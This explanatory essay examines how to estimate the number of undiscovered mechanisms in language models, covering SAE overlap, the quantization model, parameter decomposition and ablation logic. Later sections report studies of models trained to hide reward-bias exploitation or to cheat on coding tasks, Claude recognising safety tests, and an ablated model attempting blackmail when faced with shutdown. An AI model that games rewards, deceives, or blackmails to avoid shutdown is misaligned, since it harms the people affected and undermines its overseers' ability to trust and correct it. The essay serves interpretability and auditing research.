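If a model has a fixed number of features, larger searches should overlap more. With 3,333 features, two searches that find 1,000 each should share 30% of what they find, and two that find 2,000 each should share 60%. But when Paulo and Belrose made their SAEs for Pythia larger, the overlap fell, so the estimated total number of features grew faster than the SAEs did. That would be very strange if the estimate measured a fixed number of things inside the model.

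Nine SAEs were also trained on Pythia with different seeds. If each feature in one SAE had an independent 42% chance of appearing in any other, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, of that SAE's features would be missing from all eight others. The actual figure was about 35%. It fell slowly as more seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. By the Good-Turing formula, about 35% of the features in a tenth SAE would not appear in any of the first nine.

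The overlap also depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a recent design that allows a fixed number of active features. An older design, which penalises the total size of the activations, gave more consistent features. Earlier researchers had reported that small SAEs of this older kind, trained on GPT-2, shared over 90% of their features. With an overlap of 90%, capture-recapture would imply a total only 11% larger than the dictionary.

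### Which assumptions fail?

Capture-recapture assumes that the two searches are independent and that every feature is equally easy to find. Two SAEs violate both assumptions, because both use the same activations from the same text and search for directions of which only a few are active at once. Neither will find a mechanism that the text never triggers, or one that isn't a direction, so the estimate omits these mechanisms. Suppose the network in the example has 5,000 features, and neither search can find 1,667 of them. The searches would still find 1,000 features each, with 300 in common, and the estimate would still be 3,333. The estimate is also too low, but by less, if the same features are easy for both searches to find and the same ones are hard.

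The opposite error occurs if two searches describe the same thing differently. One SAE might have separate features for "blue" and "square" while the other has a single feature for "blue square". Suppose 300 of the 700 unmatched features in each search are the same 300 under different descriptions. The true overlap is then 600, and the estimate should be 1,000 × 1,000 / 600, or about 1,667, half the original figure.

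The unmatched features make it hard to tell which error is larger. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted well when it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside words, often in non-English text, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. The country-name feature looks like a real feature that the second SAE missed. However, the second SAE could have spread the same information over several features, and a one-to-one matching wouldn't reveal that.

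Features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had better explanations on average, so some of the unmatched ones may be arbitrary products of training, though many others were easy to interpret. We don't know the size of either error, so we can't say whether 437,000 is too high or too low for Llama, even as a count of features.

### What if most mechanisms are rarely used?

Estimators also struggle when most species are rare, and there is a theory on which most of a model's mechanisms would be. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why larger models predict text better along a smooth curve, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They proposed that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a fact or a method for adding numbers, and a model has either learned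 it or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and their frequencies follow a power law. The $k$-th most used quantum helps to predict a share $p_k$ of tokens:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and learning any quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta is then left with an avoidable loss proportional to the combined share of all the later ones, which gives

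$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

This is the smooth curve that researchers observe, built out of many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first showed that this can happen in an artificial task made of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Its average loss fell smoothly even though it learned individual puzzles abruptly.

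For real language models, they measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083, using six Pythia models of increasing size. Putting this value into the formula for $p_k$ gives the following frequencies:

| Rank of the quantum | Tokens that need it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 1 in 150 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 40 million |

Michaud and colleagues' model implies a prediction about ablation, though they don't discuss it in these terms. Suppose that removing only the quantum at rank 1,000 raised the loss by 5 on every token that needs it. The average loss on ordinary text would rise by only about 0.0002. Removing almost any one quantum would therefore look harmless on ordinary text, even if it completely destroyed a skill. On a test made up entirely of tokens that need that skill, the same ablation would raise the average loss by 5, but an experimenter can build such a test only after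 guessing that the skill exists.

The power law also makes species estimators unreliable for counting quanta. Suppose a model has learned the first million quanta and a researcher could somehow identify the one in use on each of 10,000 tokens. Under the power law, she would see about 4,000 different quanta. Using the Good-Turing estimate, she would correctly conclude that about a third of further uses would involve a quantum she hadn't seen. But Chao1 would put the total at around 23,000, which is too low by a factor of more than 40. Chao1 is only a lower bound, so the result isn't wrong, but it is nearly useless here.

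It isn't clear that language models work this way. To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped them by gradient. A token's gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that token, so tokens that depend on the same part of the model should have similar gradients. Many groups did correspond to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicts −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

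*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* describes the assumption that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta, as probably its riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. That could mean that several quanta contribute to each prediction, or that there are no quanta and learning is gradual. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory can predict well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training.

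Even if the theory is right, it doesn't give the total number of quanta. That would be roughly the number of parameters in the model divided by the number each quantum takes up, which nobody has measured. The theory does predict ratios, but they are very sensitive to $\alpha$. To halve its avoidable loss, a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta if $\alpha$ is 0.083, and about 9,100 times as many if it is 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020.

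### Counting the pieces of a network's weights

A count of mechanisms would mean more if it stopped rising when researchers allowed for more of them. The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, comes closest to this. They allowed for 38,912 pieces in a model with 67 million parameters, and repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times that capacity. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once in a million tokens. With transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP blocks, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available.

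Adversarial ablation explains the difference. If the method replaced one general piece with a hundred specialised copies, the adversary could ruin the prediction by leaving the idle copies switched on. There is therefore little benefit in splitting a piece that does one job.

This is the best evidence so far that a network can have a definite number of parts, but there are several reasons not to treat 7,000 as the number of mechanisms.

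In the main decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues counted pieces whose average importance was above one in a million, and found 9,972. That cut-off would exclude a piece that the network needs once in 40 million tokens, and under the quantization model, most quanta could be that rare. So even if the count of regularly used pieces is steady, there could be any number of rarer ones. The important pieces also don't fully reproduce the network's performance, so the decomposition is missing something even in ordinary text.

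Counting mechanisms requires a unit, and one mechanism may need several pieces. The second layer of the model has six attention heads, but its attention matrices contain 386 pieces in use, most of them spread over several heads. One pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so that behaviour can't be assigned to a single head. In other decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that one piece took part in two unrelated computations.

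One solution is to group the pieces that are active together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tried this on the same model with different numbers of groups, doubling from 128 to 4,096. The two smallest numbers didn't allow a valid comparison. To compare the other four, he kept only some of the groups and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Averaged over three ways of forming the groups, 1,024 gave the best results, but he compared only those four numbers. Mayner also tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms were known, and it recovered them almost perfectly. But he gave it the correct number of groups, so this test doesn't show that the method can find the number by itself.

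Bushnaq and colleagues compared decompositions that started from different random seeds. They matched each piece with its most similar counterpart and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was about 0.5 for the directions that the pieces read and write, and 0.28 for whole pieces. The corresponding averages for untrained pieces were 0.13 and 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81.

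A network might have a definite number of parts even if those parts can be chosen in different ways. Any description of a flat surface needs two axes, for example, but there are infinitely many ways to draw them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that something similar may be true of networks, with a range of equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. If so, it would be a mistake to run a species estimator on two of these decompositions, because most of the mismatches would be alternative descriptions of the same weights.

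All these counts come from one small model. Bushnaq and colleagues think their method is more or less ready for models people care about, but no one has yet decomposed models of several sizes, so there is no trend to extrapolate to Claude or GPT.

### Genes that nobody understands

Biologists have a far better unit to count, the gene. They can read an organism's whole genome, list its genes and delete them one at a time, but they still have a lot to discover.

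Deleting a gene is much like an ablation, and the result depends on the conditions. About 80% of yeast genes can be deleted with no obvious effect on cells growing in a rich medium. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, grew the deletion strains in more than a thousand other experiments, with various drugs and forms of stress, and found a measurable effect on growth for 97% of the deletions. Most of the genes that had looked dispensable therefore mattered under some condition. Similarly, an experimenter who ablates every part of a language model but tests it only on ordinary text could miss mechanisms that matter on other inputs.

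Biologists can also know that a gene is necessary without knowing what it does. In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, Hutchison and colleagues (2016) set out to build a living cell with as few genes as possible. Their first design, based largely on existing biological knowledge, didn't produce a living cell. They then used better deletion experiments to find genes that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well, and put these back. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, of which 149 had unknown functions at publication.

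## Does a large ablation effect make further hidden mechanisms more likely?

A large ablation effect is weak evidence about how many mechanisms remain undiscovered. It limits how many other routes to the lost capability the model could have, and it often means that other parts helped produce that capability. But the number of undiscovered mechanisms elsewhere in the model depends on things an ablation doesn't measure, especially how likely earlier searches were to find them.

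### The case for more

The argument that many more mechanisms remain undiscovered usually starts from when the J-space was found. Researchers had looked inside language models for years before *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described it in July 2026. If they could miss something this important, the argument goes, their methods must be poor, and they have probably missed much else.

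But Gurnee and colleagues list earlier results that may have detected part of the J-space. One group used the logit lens to read the unstated middle step of a two-step question from a model's middle layers, and changed the answer by intervening on what they read. Another found traces of English in the middle layers of models that were processing other languages. A third described a "synergistic core" in the middle layers and also linked it to global workspace theory. Nanda writes that he already suspected such a space existed. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how early in training the J-space emerges or how it depends on model size, so it is also unclear how long there had been anything to find.

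Even a discovery that really did take years is a poor measurement of the search. Suppose researchers have the same chance $h$ of finding a mechanism in each year and first find it in year 5. The probability of that is

$$(1-h)^4\,h$$

which is highest when $h$ is 0.2. But one discovery leaves a very wide range. At the 95% level, it is compatible with any yearly chance from about 0.5% to 60%.

New tools also change the chance of finding further mechanisms. Nanda and his collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen from 25 passages, and Anthropic's tests suggest that a single passage is enough for a usable one. Researchers can now look for a J-space in a new model quickly and with little data, so their past record of finding such structures is a poor guide to how often they will find them in future. That record may still apply to mechanisms the lens can't detect.

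In another invited commentary on the research, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, draw a more modest lesson. They say that neither they nor Anthropic's team expected these results, and that such surprises should make people less confident about future findings. They are warning against confidently dismissing the possibility that language models could be conscious, but the same reasoning, applied to mechanisms, widens the range of plausible totals in both directions. Someone who had confidently expected ten more mechanisms should now give more weight to the possibility that there are only three, or as many as fifty.

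Another argument that hidden mechanisms are more likely is that whatever survives the removal must have some other cause. Claude still writes fluent text without most of its J-space contents, so something else must produce that text. But it may be a mechanism that researchers already know, such as induction heads, or the part of the J-space that the ablation left in place. It is also an odd argument to base on a large effect, because smaller effects leave more capabilities intact. By this reasoning, removing a part that does nothing would give the best evidence for hidden mechanisms.

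The strongest argument that further hidden mechanisms are more likely is that each search method finds only what it is built to find. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Researchers can propose concepts that a network might use and look for matching components, or they can divide the network into parts first and then try to work out what each part does. The first approach can't find a concept that nobody thought to propose. For example, a small transformer learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2, by using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and they wouldn't have found it by searching for the carrying that people do when they add.

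Two lenses applied to the same model can also give different results. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim from users. The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was unrelated to either. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions, so an auditor using only that lens would have missed them.

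If a method can't detect a certain kind of mechanism at all, the mechanisms it does find are no evidence about that kind. So researchers can't rule out further mechanisms, but this argument gives them no reason to expect a particular number.

### The case for fewer

The main argument that a large ablation effect makes further mechanisms less likely applies to a single capability. If a model had two independent routes to an answer, as in the OR gate described earlier, removing one would not lower its score. So if removing a part lowers the score to chance, no other route was sufficient on the questions tested.

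This inference is sound as long as the ablation left the other route working. That is hard to guarantee for the J-space, because the ablation removes up to ten directions at every token position in many layers. A second route that used one of those directions even briefly would fail too. The swap experiments provide better evidence because they change much less of the model. When the experimenters held a concept's J-space contents fixed and swapped the rest of its representation, only 6% of answers changed to match the new concept. An independent route outside the J-space would presumably have changed more answers.

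The inference doesn't apply to parts that work in series, where each part needs the output of the one before. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to recognise that the animal is a spider, pass that concept to later layers, look up the number of legs and write "8". Removing any one of these steps reduces the score to chance, so a total loss doesn't show how many other parts are necessary.

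At least one step in the series is unexplained for the J-space, because Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that brings concepts into it. The length of a line of text appears there when someone asks for it but not when the model is only deciding where to break the line, so something must control entry. Butlin and colleagues point out that there could be several such mechanisms, and give the hypothetical example of one for concepts useful in arithmetic and another for those useful in creative writing. The discovery of the J-space therefore points to at least one more mechanism, because the contents of the J-space have to come from somewhere. That would be equally true if removing the J-space did only slight damage.

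Nor does the inference apply to other capabilities, since mechanisms that serve only untested tasks don't affect the score.

### Why ablation effects don't add up to 100%

Even if removing the J-space eliminates 100% of a model's two-step reasoning, other mechanisms behind that reasoning may remain to be found, because ablation effects don't have to add up to 100% the way shares do. In the AND gate described earlier, where the model needs both parts, removing either one eliminates all of the performance above chance, so the two effects add up to 200%. In the OR gate, removing either part alone has no effect, so they add up to 0%. The effects do add up to 100% if the parts contribute independently, but that is unlikely in a model where later parts respond to earlier ones.

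Shapley values always add up to the full performance, even when the experimenter has left a part off the list, so they can't show that a part is missing. Suppose a capability needs parts A, B and C, but the experimenter knows only about A and B. C stays on throughout the experiment, so A and B each receive 50%, for a total of 100%. If the experimenter later discovers C and includes it, each part receives a third, and the total is still 100%.

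### Calculating from the detection probability

The number of undiscovered mechanisms can be calculated from the number found if researchers know the detection probability $p$, the chance that their search finds a mechanism that is there. If a model has $N$ mechanisms and $p$ is the same for all of them, a search finds $pN$ on average and misses $(1-p)N$. The number missed for each one found is therefore

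$$\frac{(1-p)N}{pN} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Detection probability | Mechanisms missed for each one found |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 19 |

If researchers find 12 mechanisms with a search that detects 20% of them, they should expect about 48 more, but only one or two more if the search detects 90%. This estimate is calculated from the number found and the detection rate, without using the size of the ablation effect.

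The ratio is an average over many models or many searches, and it can mislead in a single case. Suppose researchers knew that models of a certain kind have ten mechanisms on average, and that the number in any one model follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If their search has a 0.2 probability of detecting each mechanism, they should expect eight undiscovered mechanisms in every model, whether they found none or five. A discovery changes the estimate of how many remain only because nobody knows the average in advance.

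Estimating $p$ from the mechanisms already found overestimates how well the search works. Suppose a model has 20 mechanisms, ten that are easy to find (with a probability of 0.9) and ten that are hard (0.1). On average, a search finds nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones. The average detection probability among those ten is 0.82. Putting this figure into the formula gives about two undiscovered mechanisms, but there are ten.

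A better way to measure $p$ is to plant known mechanisms and see how many a search detects. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One was the model with the hidden aim of exploiting biases, and the other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the second model's answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, but almost never did so in a comparison model.

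The lens therefore succeeded in both cases, but two successes don't rule out a low detection rate. A lens that detects only 22% of mechanisms would still succeed both times in about 5% of such tests, and researchers using it would miss about 3.5 mechanisms for each one they found. The test was also easier than a real search. Gurnee and colleagues knew what each model had learned and counted words chosen to match it, while an auditor would have to notice those words among many others. Nanda adds that training a model to have one narrow trait can make it represent the subject all the time, so planted mechanisms may be easier to detect than those that arise on their own.

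The detection probability also varies with the kind of behaviour, so there may be no single value of $p$ to put into the formula. In Anthropic's tests of an automated auditor, the Jacobian lens did about as well as a more compute-intensive method on some problems, but much worse on unexpected changes of language and on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Nanda doesn't know why, but suggests that reward hacking may be hard to express in a single token, since a word like "reward" has several meanings.

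### Are important mechanisms easier to find?

The size of an ablation effect matters if important mechanisms are easier or harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 4 important mechanisms and 16 minor ones. The table compares two searches that find the same number of mechanisms on average.

| | Search that favours important mechanisms | Search that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an important one | 0.80 | 0.32 |
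| Chance of finding a minor one | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Total found | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Important ones missed | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Minor ones missed | 12.8 | 10.9 |

Both searches miss 13.6 mechanisms, but the first misses almost only minor ones, while the second misses most of the important ones. The implications of finding an important mechanism late therefore depend on the kind of search. If the search favours important mechanisms and still took years to find this one, it is probably even worse at finding minor ones. If it doesn't favour them, the size of the ablation effect doesn't change the estimate of how many mechanisms remain undiscovered.

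Older evidence from image classifiers suggests that ease of interpretation and importance can be unrelated. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in their 2018 paper *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

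Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8 and is easy to label a cat detector. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0 and is much harder to label. Morcos and colleagues ablated units and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much its removal reduced the network's accuracy. Researchers who studied only the units that were easy to label could therefore have missed the most important ones.

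Bolei Zhou and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing a single unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity did help predict that damage. If removing a cat detector makes a network fail on cats, its average accuracy over a thousand classes barely changes. So whether interpretable units are important depends partly on whether the test measures overall performance or one narrow ability.

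The same thing happens in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads that relay J-space contents between token positions. Disabling them changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, while disabling random heads changed it at 2%. But when the experimenters injected a concept into the model's activations and asked it to report what it noticed, disabling the heads reduced its success rate from 54% to 9%. A search for large effects on ordinary text would probably have missed these heads.

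The J-space also provides some evidence that directions which are easy to read can be unusually influential. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the directions written by individual neurons no more than random ones. This differs from what Morcos and colleagues found, but the results are compatible because the two studies used different measures of what is easy to interpret. The lens selects directions by their average effect on later words. Butlin and colleagues point out that such a method should be expected to find directions with large effects inside the model. Its success is therefore evidence that a search can be designed to favour important mechanisms, but not that older searches did so.

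Most SAE features, by contrast, don't align with the J-space, and these are mainly features for syntax and other low-level processing. A researcher who examined SAE features in no particular order would have spent most of their time on them. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, but also many more unimportant ones. Nobody has yet measured how much more likely any of these methods is to find important mechanisms than unimportant ones, so we can't use a large ablation effect to estimate how many mechanisms remain undiscovered.

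### Ablations that bring out or reverse unwanted behaviour

These distinctions matter for claims about safety because people may want to conclude from an ablation that they have found whatever makes a model misbehave. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude plays an office assistant that is about to be shut down and has information it could use to blackmail the executive responsible for the shutdown. While Sonnet 4.5 reads the scenario, the lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognises the scenario as artificial. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for a set of these words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

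| | Intact model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. That wasn't the only reason, since the ablated model still declined in the large majority of runs and gave ethical reasons.

Nanda objects that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. Once a model writes that a scenario is a test, that sentence becomes part of its input and affects what it does next. Blocking those words could therefore change the model's behaviour without changing whether it had detected the test. Nanda still expects a real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

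There were about 52 such runs, 29% of 180. If not mentioning a test were enough by itself to raise the blackmail rate to 13 in 180, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. This supports Nanda's expectation, but not conclusively, because the model left out any mention of a test without intervention, perhaps mostly on versions of the scenario that were less likely to lead to blackmail anyway. A better control would stop the model from mentioning a test without changing its activations.

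Even if recognition of the test was the cause, the result doesn't reveal a separate mechanism for blackmail. The ablated model could have treated the situation as real and used its ordinary abilities to understand threats and plan ahead. The experiment did reveal a behaviour that the intact model had not shown in 180 runs.

In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted each of 10,000 partly completed tasks with a request to reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection based on ethical principles. They trained the model only on these reflections and never asked for one during testing. They argued that if the model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say if interrupted should also affect its behavior when it isn't interrupted.

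Gurnee and colleagues gave the model two tests. In the first, it had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one instead. In the second, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest). They then removed lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

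| Average dishonesty score | Invented bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the invented bug, the training lowered the score by 0.18 and the ablation raised it by 0.15, undoing about 83% of the improvement. On the deceptive role, the training lowered the score by 0.33 and the ablation raised it by 0.18, which looks like a reversal of just over half. But the ablation also made the original model more dishonest, raising its score by 0.10. With the words removed from both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower, so by this comparison about three quarters of the improvement survived.

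The gain that survives the ablation is better evidence of something undiscovered than the ablation's large effect is. The trained model is more honest than the original even with these words removed, so the training must have changed something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it changed other J-space contents that weren't on their list, or something the lens doesn't capture. Their list included only words about ethics and reflection, so the ablation couldn't have removed a change that appeared in the lens as other words. Nanda warns that removing a lens vector usually removes only a fraction of the concept, so some of the surviving gain could come from the same ethical concepts rather than from anything new.

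Routine tasks can bypass the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could do the same if training had reinforced it often enough. A search of the J-space could also miss a plan that depends on a concept with no single-token name. Finding nothing is therefore more reassuring when the search was more likely to detect a harmful aim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an aim, and then finds no sign of it. The probability falls to about 2% if the search would detect the aim 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would detect it 20% of the time.

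### Mechanisms that are inactive during the test

A mechanism can be dormant, meaning that it does nothing on the inputs in a test but would matter on others. Ablating it on the test inputs doesn't change the output, just as if the mechanism weren't there. An experimenter usually needs the right input to expose a dormant mechanism, whereas they can expose a backup by removing the part it stands in for.

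The model that learned to cheat on programming tasks is an example of this dependence on input. After further safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chat but still misbehaved on longer coding tasks it did on its own. When Gurnee and colleagues used prompts unrelated to coding, they found no sign of the problem in the lens. On simple coding requests, however, words about deception appeared there even when the model had no opportunity to cheat. An auditor could therefore have found signs of the problem without finding a task on which the model would misbehave, but would have needed to use prompts about coding.

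Testers can limit how often a behaviour occurs even if they never see it. If it occurs in a fraction $r$ of cases, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in 180 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 1.7%. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a case.

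The bound also requires the trials to be independent, and drawn from the same kinds of input that the model will receive in use. The blackmail experiment met neither condition fully. Its 180 runs came from six prompts, and repeated runs of one prompt may tend to turn out alike. In the worst case, where every run of a prompt gives the same result, there were really only six trials, and the rate on similar prompts could be as high as 39%. (The rule of three would give 50%, but the approximation is poor for so few trials.)

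The second condition is harder to meet, because a model may be able to tell a test from real use. A bound of 1.7% applies to scenarios like the ones in the test, most of which the intact model openly identified as artificial. After the ablation, it attempted blackmail in about 7% of runs. Although this doesn't contradict the bound, since the ablation changed the model, it suggests that the bound might not hold in a situation the model believed to be real. More runs of the same six prompts wouldn't solve this problem.

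Ablating one known mechanism on more inputs does little to rule out dormant mechanisms. To find them, researchers need either more varied inputs or a method that can detect a mechanism before it acts.

### Could researchers list every feature?

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by listing every feature a model can represent. They could then check the list for dangerous features without having to find the inputs that activate them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, Nelson Elhage and colleagues presented this as a promising way to gain confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. They thought that being able to make statements about all of a model's features would be a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. People now often call this idea enumerative safety.

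Searching a network's internals for hidden mechanisms is appealing because no behavioural test can cover every input, while a dormant mechanism has to exist somewhere in the weights. Current methods lose part of this advantage because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is unlikely to learn a feature that its training texts never activate. The researcher therefore still needs inputs that activate the mechanism, but for training the SAE rather than for testing behaviour.

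Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in a 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, that the idea would fail even with a complete list, because whether a feature is dangerous or safe depends on how the model combines it with others. Gurnee and colleagues report an example, though they don't discuss it in these terms. The word "fake" appeared in the lens when Claude recognised an artificial scenario, when it noticed that someone had fed it fabricated search results, and when it was about to insert an invented bug into a program and present it as a discovery. Any capable model needs a feature for fakery, and an auditor who found one on a list would not know which of these uses to expect.

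Defenders can reply that the list was only meant as a first step, and that researchers would go on to examine how the features interact. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the task much larger, because a thousand features form about half a million pairs and a harmful plan may involve far more than two features. Gurnee and colleagues raise a related problem with their own method. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader learns that these concepts are present but not how the model has related them.

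A more modest defence is that an incomplete list is still useful. Nanda, who sees the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses, doesn't expect it to flag everything important, but he thinks almost no existing method does. For example, Claude ignored the fabricated search results without saying why. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have guessed from the transcript that Claude had taken them for an attack, but the words "fake" and "injection" in the lens pointed to that explanation. A tool for generating hypotheses only has to be right often enough to be worth checking, while a tool for certifying that a model has no dangerous mechanism would have to miss almost nothing.

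Researchers could test how close a list comes to that standard by planting mechanisms that the people making the list don't know about. If they planted 30 and the list included all of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of misses. That bound would apply only to mechanisms like the planted ones, and researchers can plant only the kinds they have already thought of.
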